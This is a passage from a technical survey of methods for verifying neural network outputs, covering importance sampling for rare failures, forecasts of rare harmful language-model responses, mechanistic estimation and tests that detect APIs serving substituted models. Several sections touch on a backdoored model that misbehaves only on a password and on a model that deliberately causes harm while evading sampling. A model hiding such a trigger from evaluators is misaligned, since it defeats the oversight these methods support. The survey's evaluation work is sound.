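*Another AI Breakthrough* (Twyman) describes an AI result from October 2026, an algorithm for 3-SAT that contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. It had also implied that estimating every network's failure probability to within a factor of two takes exponential time, which no longer follows. But the new algorithm's running time still grows enormously with the size of the formula, and P ≠ NP would still rule out a polynomial-time estimator.

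If randomness can always be removed from efficient algorithms, an efficient program that makes no random choices could estimate any network's failure rate to within 0.01, with no need for a confidence level. This would matter mainly for absolute error, and an error of 0.01 is far too large to distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from zero.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are common, and corrects for the change. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ in the model under test and $q(y)$ its probability in the proposal. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if $y$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. From $n$ samples of the proposal, the estimated failure probability is

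$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

A failure that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the model does counts as a thousandth of a failure. If the proposal can produce every failure that the model can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs approaches the true probability.

Suppose a model fails in one recognizable way with probability one in a million, and the proposal fails in that way half the time. Each failure then has weight 0.000002. A run of 1,000 samples contains about 500 failures, which gives an estimate of one in a million with a standard error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need a billion samples to be as precise.

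Now suppose the model also fails in a second way that the engineer didn't think of.

| Failure | Probability in the model | Probability in the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 | 0.000002 |
| Second kind | 9 in a million | 1 in a million | 9 |

The true failure probability is 10 in a million. In 99.9% of runs, the 1,000 samples contain no failure of the second kind, and the estimate is again about one in a million, a tenth of the true value. In the remaining 0.1%, a single such failure raises the estimate to about 0.9%, which is 900 times too high. These rare overestimates bring the average up to exactly 10 in a million, so the method is unbiased even though the estimate from almost every run is far too low. The standard error calculated from a typical run is still about 3%, so the usual check doesn't reveal the problem.

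Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, work out how many samples are enough. If $A$ is the set of failures and $p(y \mid A)$ is the probability of $y$ given that the model fails, the number is roughly

$$n \approx \exp\!\left(\sum_{y\in A} p(y\mid A)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid A)}{q(y)}\right).$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the proposal matches the model's own failures. The formula works well when the logarithm inside it varies little from one failure to another. In that case, an estimate from far fewer samples than the formula gives is probably too low. Using the formula requires knowing how the model fails, which is usually what the engineer is trying to find out.

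The estimate gives no guaranteed upper limit on the true probability, but it does give a lower limit with 95% confidence. The estimate is never negative and its average is the true probability, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of runs. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives the lower limit, which in the example is 5 in 100 million.

There is no comparable upper limit. The engineer could draw a tenth of the samples from the model itself to keep every weight at 10 or below. But a run of 1,000 would then include only about 100 samples from the model, and if none of them showed a new kind of failure, the engineer could rule out only new kinds with a combined probability above about 3%.

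### Four methods on small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a model would choose a particular target token. They compared importance sampling with methods that don't need to find any input that produces the token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each model always chose its most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. They defined eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and drew each token of an input independently.

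For each model and input distribution, the true probabilities were first measured by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Then 256 target tokens were picked with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was allowed 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens.

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling** favors input tokens that raise the target's score. It estimates each token's effect separately and still draws the tokens independently.
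- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling** takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time where the target's score is high. It can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.
- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition** runs the model on ordinary random inputs and splits the final internal activity for each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and counts how many would produce the target. This assumes that the two parts are independent.
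- **Gaussian Logit Difference** fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses the curve's tail as the estimate.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

This error depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true value. It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. It penalizes underestimates more heavily, which suits safety work.

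Both importance sampling methods had lower average errors than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving the same well-chosen number for every token. The importance sampling method with independent tokens did better than the random walk on smaller models and worse on larger ones. Which of the two did better also depended on the inputs. For example, the independent-token method did much better on random Spanish tokens, while the random walk did better on random hexadecimal strings.

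These scores are probably better than the methods would achieve in practice. Some methods often returned 0, for which the error is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An engineer who needs such a method has no true probabilities to fit a formula to. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

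Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, and that can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen output, so the estimated probability would be 0. But if we treat the output bits as random, the probability of any particular output is about $2^{-256}$.

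### Rare harmful responses from language models

An engineer can calculate the probability that a language model gives any sampled response to a fixed prompt, so the importance weights are easy to compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a modified copy of each model, which was more likely to give harmful responses, as the proposal distribution.

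Testing only one response per request can miss harmful outputs. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, 74.0% of the requests led to at least one harmful response. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

Importance sampling then matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful response, so it doesn't test the method on much rarer responses. Leaving out these requests also inflates the plain-sampling estimates used as a reference. If a request has a true probability of one in 100,000, there is about a 10% chance that 10,000 samples contain a harmful response. The comparison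 then includes that request with an estimated probability of at least one in 10,000.

For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response was 5 in a trillion. That number is too small to check by plain sampling, and the true probability could be much higher if Phi-4 has ways of responding harmfully that the modified copy rarely uses. Angell and colleagues used a single modified copy of each model for all requests, which makes such a mismatch more likely for some requests. They also used a language model to judge harmfulness, and its mistakes carry over into the estimates.

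Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewording. Plain sampling confirmed that rewordings with high estimates produced harmful responses. A very low probability for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the probability is also low for a nearly identical prompt.

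### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A deployed model may receive a million times as many prompts as its developer can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst of those prompts from a small test set. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that a response shows the unwanted behavior. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Their forecast assumes that, for large $n$,

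$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$. This form comes from the Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that the largest values of a sample can approach under fairly general conditions. They take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, transform them so that the formula becomes a straight line, and extend that line.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds the first two values below. The exponent halves from 8 to 4, and the formula continues the pattern.

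| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-8}$ | Test |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | Test |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2}$ | Forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1}$ | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

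Most of these tests used the probability of one specific text, which is quick to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and searched them for a telltale keyword. Its average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The extrapolation assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which fails if attackers adapt. It also assumes that the straight line begins within the part of the tail that the test set reaches, and that it continues beyond it. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain password could break the last assumption. If one prompt in 10 million contains the password, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, so the ten highest scores will contain no sign of it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three powers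 of ten. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has measured its error at that scale.

### Estimating from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate rare failures by analyzing how the network computes its output. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. A program classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

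$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Observing one catastrophe by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million runs in total for a rough estimate, or about 100 million per condition for a standard error of 10%.

Real networks have much more complicated structure. The center doesn't expect people to understand it and instead wants an algorithm that reads a formal explanation, possibly as long as the network's list of weights. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture about how well such an algorithm can do. For every network architecture $M$, it says, there is an estimator $G$ that works for any weights $\theta$ if it also receives a suitable explanation $\pi$. The explanation may be at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator must satisfy three conditions:

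1. It takes at most about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. Its average squared error is no larger than that of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs:

$$E_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,E_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\right].$$

3. It is mechanistic.

Here $x$ is the random input, and $c$ is a second random input called the context. The context requires the estimator to answer many different questions about the network; without it, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

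"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure instead of assuming that the cases it has checked are typical. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network with $n$-bit inputs returns 0 on average, but it returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would answer $100/2^n$, because it has established an output of 1 for only those 100 inputs.

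The principle would not by itself solve the problem of rare outputs. For a probability of $10^{-18}$ and a budget of a million runs, the second condition allows a typical error of $10^{-12}$, a million times the probability itself. An estimator that always returned 0 would meet that condition. The center hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but this is a further conjecture.

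### Progress on random networks

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported a mechanistic method that matched sampling in estimating the probability that a random point lies on the correct side of many random planes. The center also reported a proof sketch for networks with random weights and partial results for a two-layer network with a trained second layer.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) completed a proof for random networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. MLPs are networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The method starts from normally distributed inputs and calculates how each layer changes their distribution. For example, if a ReLU's input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output can be calculated without sampling as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40.

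The method follows many units at once by tracking their cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how far the joint distribution departs from a normal one. Multiplying by weights changes the cumulants by an exact formula. At each non-linear step, the method uses a polynomial approximation and drops the higher cumulants, which causes its errors.

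For networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that this method reaches an average squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

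Another test of rare outputs estimated how often a unit in the last hidden layer of a random network would exceed 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method had a typical relative error below 30% for probabilities near 2 in a million. Plain sampling with the same amount of computation would usually give an estimate of 0. The method outperformed every alternative tested for probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million. In earlier experiments, including Wu and Hilton's, importance sampling was more accurate than estimates from internal activity, so this result is an advance, though only for untrained networks.

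Trained networks remain an open problem. Training gives the weights useful structure, and a method that treats them as random may miss the structure that causes a failure. Wu and colleagues expect that a good estimate will need information about how training set the weights.

### Why a structural estimate is not a guarantee

In the example with three conditions, the individual probabilities imply only that the combined probability lies between 0 and one in a million. It is 0 if the conditions never occur together and one in a million if they always do. The figure of $10^{-18}$ comes from assuming that the conditions are independent.

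A very small departure from independence can make the estimate far too low. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three conditions at once. Each condition's own probability then changes by at most 0.1%, but the probability of a catastrophe is at least one in a billion, which is a billion times the estimate. Three million samples would include such an input only 0.3% of the time. The samples can therefore give a confidence level for the three separate probabilities, but not for the estimate obtained by multiplying them.

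One could use the weights to prove that events are independent, and multiplying their probabilities would then give a sound result. Structural estimates usually presume independence where the analysis has found no reason to doubt it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a 3-SAT formula with three clauses. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so presuming independence gives $(7/8)^3$, or 67.0%, as the probability of satisfying all three. The true probability is 62.5%.

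With more clauses, the estimate can be a probability that no formula could have. If we draw 200 random clauses over 30 variables, the same calculation gives $(7/8)^{200}$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$. But there are only $2^{30}$ assignments, so the true probability is either 0 or at least $9 \times 10^{-10}$. The estimate is exactly the average probability over all formulas drawn this way. Most of them have no solution, and a few have a probability hundreds of times higher than the estimate.

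Wu and colleagues' theorem also concerns an average, here over random weights. It limits how many random networks can have large errors, but not the error of any particular network. We could state a confidence level for a network only if its weights were drawn at random from the same distribution, and a trained network's weights aren't.

The Alignment Research Center raises several objections to its own earlier approach, which models one layer at a time. In one example, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function $h(x)$ and passes on both $x$ and the result. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. A layer-by-layer estimate that can't model $h$ treats the two results as independent coin flips and gives an output of 1 a probability of one half.

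One remedy would be to consider only internal states that some real input can produce. The estimate could then be above 0 only if those states included an actual failure, and finding one may be infeasible. If the method also allows states that no real input can produce, it gives wrong estimates for networks that check their own calculations for consistency, as in the example.

The center also accepts that computing accurate estimates is NP-hard in general. It hopes for estimates just good enough to detect a system that sometimes causes harm deliberately. It argues that if training built this tendency into the weights, a second process running alongside training could record how this happened and pass that record to the estimator. This seems plausible when the harmful behavior developed gradually, but nobody has yet built such a process for a deep trained network.

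Even then, the estimate would depend on an unverified explanation. The matching sampling principle doesn't require the explanation to be checkable, and the center argues that some true explanations can't be. For example, if training tried many sets of weights and happened to keep one that fails unusually often, there may be no short proof of this, and the explanation would have to include it as an unproven claim. A compact proof built on a poor explanation still gives a correct bound, though a weaker one, whereas a structural estimate based on a false explanation can be wrong by any amount, in either direction.

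## Can the whole distribution be verified, and not just one probability?

The methods so far mostly verify one property at a time. To cover every property at once, including those nobody thought to check, engineers usually compare the whole output distribution with a reference and bound the distance between the two.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ give to any event, where an event is any set of outputs. For outputs that can be listed,

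$$d(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

Suppose one model answers a question with "yes" 50% of the time, "no" 30% and "unsure" 20%, while another gives the same answers 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. The distance between their output distributions is 0.10, because the probabilities of "yes" differ by 10 percentage points and no event differs by more.

If the distance is at most 0.01, a property that holds 95% of the time under the reference distribution holds between 94% and 96% of the time under the other. This bound is little help with rare events, because a failure with a probability of one in a billion under the reference could still have a probability of 1% under the other.

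### Different, close or identical

No finite sample can show that two distributions are identical, just as no number of successful trials can show that a network never fails. Suppose a company answers one request in a billion, chosen at random, with a model other than the one it advertises. It will pass a test of a million responses almost exactly as often as an honest company would.

A sample can show that a network's output distribution differs from a reference distribution. A single output that the reference can't produce proves the difference, and unusual frequencies are statistical evidence of it. A sample can also support the claim, at a stated confidence level, that the distance between the two distributions is below a stated limit.

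When a network has few possible outputs, we can estimate the whole distribution by estimating the probability of each output. An event is a set of outputs, so $k$ outputs give $2^k$ events. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large error for each event, and summing these bounds shows that the chance of any event being off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2^k e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. For the aircraft network's five pieces of advice, about 32,000 samples are enough to estimate the whole distribution to within a distance of 0.01 at 95% confidence. For 1,000 possible outputs, the same formula gives about 3.5 million samples.

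### A band for a single number

A network that outputs one number may have infinitely many possible outputs, but the numbers have an order. Let $F(y)$ be the probability of an output of at most $y$, and $F_n(y)$ the share of $n$ independent samples that are at most $y$. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which SAVER relies on, states that

$$P\!\left(\sup_y |F_n(y)-F(y)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

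With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{\ln(40)/20{,}000}$, or about 0.014. If 30% of a network's sampled price predictions are at most $200,000, the true probability lies between 28.6% and 31.4%. The same margin holds at every price at once, which gives a band around the whole distribution function. The band requires only samples, though for some small networks a program can calculate the function exactly from the weights.

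A narrow band doesn't imply a small total variation distance. Suppose one network's outputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and another network gives the same outputs rounded to three decimal places. Their distribution functions never differ by more than 0.0005. But the event "the output has at most three decimal places" has probability 0 for the first network and 1 for the second, so the total variation distance is 1. The band limits the error in the probability that an output is at most $y$, and limits the error for an interval to twice that, but it doesn't limit the error for every set of outputs.

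### Counting coincidences

Text has no useful order, and there are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each. Identity testing has a more limited goal, which is to tell whether two distributions are equal or at least a distance $\varepsilon$ apart. The engineer knows the reference distribution and draws samples from the other.

In *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, Paninski solves this for a uniform reference by counting how often two samples are equal. Two independent samples are equal with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. With $m$ possible outputs, this sum is $1/m$ if the distribution is uniform, and at least $(1+4d^2)/m$ if it is at distance $d$ from uniform.

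Suppose there are a million possible outputs and we draw 10,000 samples, which gives about 50 million pairs of samples. About 50 of those pairs match if the distribution is uniform, and about 100 match if it is uniform over only half of the outputs and never produces the rest. If we call the distribution uniform when at most 70 pairs match, we are wrong less than 1% of the time in either case, even though 99% of the outputs never appear in the sample.

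Paninski proves that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of outputs. The proof groups the outputs in pairs and makes one member of each pair, chosen at random, slightly more probable than the other. With far fewer than $\sqrt m$ samples, few pairs contribute more than one sample, so the sample looks just like one from the uniform distribution.

Later work extended the square-root sample requirement to every known reference distribution. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) compare this requirement with the number of samples needed for two harder tasks. One is testing whether two distributions match when both are available only through samples, which is called closeness or equivalence testing. The other is accepting distributions that are merely close to the reference.

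Passing an identity test can be evidence that two distributions are close. If the test would flag any distribution more than 0.2 away at least 95% of the time, a pass gives 95% confidence that the distance is at most 0.2. But the test may also flag a distribution that is only 0.1 away. Valiant and Valiant showed that a test that reliably accepts everything within 0.1 and rejects everything beyond 0.2 needs almost as many samples as there are outputs. The table shows how the number of samples needed grows, leaving out constant factors and the effect of the distance.

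| Task | Growth with $n$ outputs | A million outputs | $10^{100}$ outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to a known reference, or far from it | $\sqrt n$ | 1,000 | $10^{50}$ |
| Two sampled distributions equal, or far apart | $n^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | $5\times10^{66}$ |
| Close to a known reference, or far from it | $n/\log n$ | 72,000 | $4\times10^{97}$ |

The last column is the relevant one for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Even the task that needs the fewest samples would take about $10^{50}$ in the worst case.

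As with a single property, greater confidence adds little to the cost. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) proves that the number of samples an identity test needs for an error probability $\delta$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}+\log(1/\delta)\right).$$

When $n$ is large, going from one error in a thousand to one in a trillion roughly doubles the number of samples.

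The square root is a worst case over all references. Valiant and Valiant also found a test whose cost depends on the particular reference $q$. According to *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016), which matches their result up to logarithmic factors by another method, the cost is about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\sum_y q(y)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

For a uniform distribution over $n$ outputs, this equals $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^2$. In a refined version, the sum leaves out the least probable outputs, up to a total probability of about $\varepsilon$. If a model gives 99% of its probability to 100 responses, testing it therefore takes about as many samples as testing a distribution over 100 outputs, however many other texts are possible. Testing takes more samples when answers are long and varied, because the probability is spread over many more texts.

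### Cheaper tests for text

An engineer who needs only the probabilities of a fixed list of events can avoid most of the sampling that verifying the whole distribution would require. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 88,000 samples are enough to estimate the probabilities of a million events to within 0.01, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate simultaneously. A single event would take about 18,000. The result covers only the events on the list, which the engineer must again choose in advance.

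A prompt can also restrict the possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and records how often it picks each. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of a single token, since models asked for a random choice favor characteristic answers. Grouping or shortening outputs can reduce the distance between two distributions but never increase it, so the distance between the restricted distributions is a lower limit on the distance between the full ones.

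Known probabilities help even more. If an engineer can calculate the probability of any response under both models, the total variation distance for a fixed prompt is an average over responses drawn from $P$:

$$d(P,Q) = E_{y\sim P}\!\left[\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right)\right].$$

The quantity in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 38,005 responses, the engineer can estimate the distance to within 0.01 at 99.9% confidence, whether there are ten possible texts or $10^{100}$. This works for two models with public weights, such as an original and a compressed copy.

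Some commercial services report token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used these to check 189 services from 10 providers for changes every hour for more than four months, requesting one token each time. At one OpenAI model's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for a test based on sampled text. The threshold for reporting a change was a rule of thumb with no proven false-alarm rate, and the check relies on the provider to report the probabilities honestly.

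Another shortcut is conditional sampling, which lets the engineer restrict the draw to a chosen set of outputs. In the earlier example, the distribution never produces half of its million possible outputs. If the engineer picks two outputs at random, half the time the distribution uses exactly one of them, and every draw restricted to that pair returns it. A uniform distribution restricted to the pair would return the same output ten times in a row only about once in 500 attempts. Testing a few random pairs is therefore enough to tell the two distributions apart, however many outputs there are. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) uses conditional sampling to test distributions over strings of unlimited length.

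### Help from a prover

In an interactive proof, a prover who knows the distribution tries to convince a verifier of a claim about it. The verifier has only a few samples and doesn't trust the prover. Chiesa and Gur introduced such proofs for properties of distributions in 2018. Herman and Rothblum then showed how to verify a distribution's entropy, its number of possible outputs and its distance from uniform. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), estimating these quantities without a prover takes nearly as many samples as there are possible outputs, while a verifier with a prover needs only about the square root of that number.

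Proving that a distribution is far from uniform can take even fewer samples. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that a constant number is enough, however many outputs there are. A guessing game shows how this is possible. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose between the unknown distribution and the uniform one, draws an output from the one chosen, and asks the prover which it was. If the distance between the two distributions is 0.5, a prover who knows the unknown distribution can guess correctly 75% of the time. If the unknown distribution is uniform, no prover can do better than 50% on average. After 100 rounds, a pass mark of 63 correct guesses separates the two cases with less than a 1% chance of error in each.

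Equality takes more samples to verify, even with a prover's help. Chiesa and Gur showed that verifying uniformity still takes about $\sqrt n$ samples. An honest prover's replies would depend only on the uniform distribution, which the verifier already knows, so the verifier could compute them alone. A proof that used fewer samples would therefore give an ordinary test that used fewer samples, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to any fully known reference, including a model with public weights. So this kind of proof doesn't let a company show, with fewer samples than an ordinary test needs, that its outputs follow the advertised model's distribution.

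### Which model does a commercial interface serve?

Many people use language models through an application programming interface (API), which takes a prompt and returns text. A provider can save money by secretly serving a smaller model, or a quantized one, whose weights are stored with fewer digits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models scored almost the same as the originals on ordinary benchmarks, so these benchmarks are a poor way to detect a substitution.

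Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. They sample responses from the API and from the published weights, and measure the similarity $k$ of two responses to the same prompt by the number of positions at which they match. The test statistic estimates

$$E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)],$$

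where $y$ and $y'$ come from one source and $z$ and $z'$ from the other. If the sources are the same, the true value is 0. Repeated simulations with the reference model show how large the estimate can become by chance.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, the test had a median power (the probability of flagging a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Power was much lower for models stored at 16-bit precision, which differ little from the originals. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 API endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models for one of nine providers. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven endpoints failed at the 1% level, at which chance alone would produce fewer than one failure.

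*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API response per prompt. For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 responses with the published model, then scores these and the API's response by how highly the published model ranks their tokens. If the API serves the same model, its response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of scores. Over 100 prompts, the positions of the API's responses should be spread evenly, and the test flags the API if they are not.

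This test was better than Gao and colleagues' at detecting most 4-bit models. But against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, its average power was 4.9%, no better than its 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues' test flagged one Mistral service in 100% of trials because the API left out the space at the start of each response. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials. The test had correctly detected a difference between the text distributions, but the missing space was not evidence of a different model.

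*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three unofficial resellers of well-known models. A fingerprinting program compared each endpoint's answers to selected questions with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. In a controlled trial with known models, fingerprinting had a false alarm rate of 3% and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test had a false alarm rate of 4.67% and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

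### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers also change the output distribution when they choose a temperature, penalize repetition or add standard instructions, often without documenting it. A test for exact equality can flag any of these changes. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore tests whether the responses fit any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

For each response, the method adds up how surprising each token is to the advertised model and compares the sum with what the model's own samples would give on average:

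$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are its mean and variance. The method first picks the temperature at which the whole batch's scores are centered on zero, which corrects for most differences in settings. It then counts the responses with $z$ above 3. The API fails if this count exceeds the 95th percentile of the counts that the most permissive legitimate configuration would produce in honest audits.

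On 26 endpoints that appeared honest based on their documentation and a short probe, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The table shows the test's power, using 200 requests and default settings, against simulated providers that advertise Qwen3.8-27B but answer some requests with another model.

| Substitute | 10% of requests replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
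| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same substitute model served by two services, so power depends on how a model is served as well as which model it is. Doubling the number of requests left the 0% result unchanged. When *API-TAIL* adapted the two earlier tests to accept the same legitimate configurations, neither detected a 10% substitution in the short-response trials. Part of those tests' original power came from treating any departure from one reference setup as suspicious.

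### Why a pass does not prove equality

Some tests can't detect certain differences, however large the sample. Suppose one model answers "A A" or "B B", each half the time, and another answers "A B" or "B A", also each half the time. In both models, each position is A half the time and B half the time. Gao and colleagues' similarity measure looks at each position separately, so its true value is 0, meaning no difference, even though the two models never give the same answer and their total variation distance is 1. They acknowledge this and chose the measure because it works well with small samples.

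Whether a model passes also depends on the prompts. Through all three resellers, Gemini-2.5-flash passed the equality test on competition mathematics and failed it on two sets of harmful requests. The fingerprinting program identified it as the advertised model every time, yet its accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through the official API. Zhang and colleagues state that passing their tests doesn't certify that a service is faithful.

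Even on the right prompts, how informative a pass is depends on the test's power. If half of all endpoints served substitutes like those in the controlled trial, Gao and colleagues' test would pass 95.33% of the honest endpoints and 18.67% of those serving substitutes. About 16% of the endpoints that passed would be serving substitutes.

A test for equality treats "different" as the claim that needs evidence, so a small sample makes a pass easier. Equivalence testing reverses this. The engineer declares a margin in advance, and the model passes only if the data show that the difference is smaller. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies this to accuracy. If two models differ in whether they answer correctly on a share $p_d$ of questions, and their true accuracies are equal, an 80% chance of passing with a margin $m$ requires about

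$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+1.282)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

questions, at a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model whose accuracy differs by the margin or more. In one comparison, two compressed versions of a model had accuracies only 0.58 percentage points apart on 1,000 mathematics questions, but exactly one of the two was right on 17.66% of them. If their true accuracies are equal, an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other takes about 3,780 questions. Singh's own formula has 0.842 in place of 1.282 and gives 2,730, which is enough for only about a 60% chance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had declared a margin in advance.

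## Does the result hold for the network in use?

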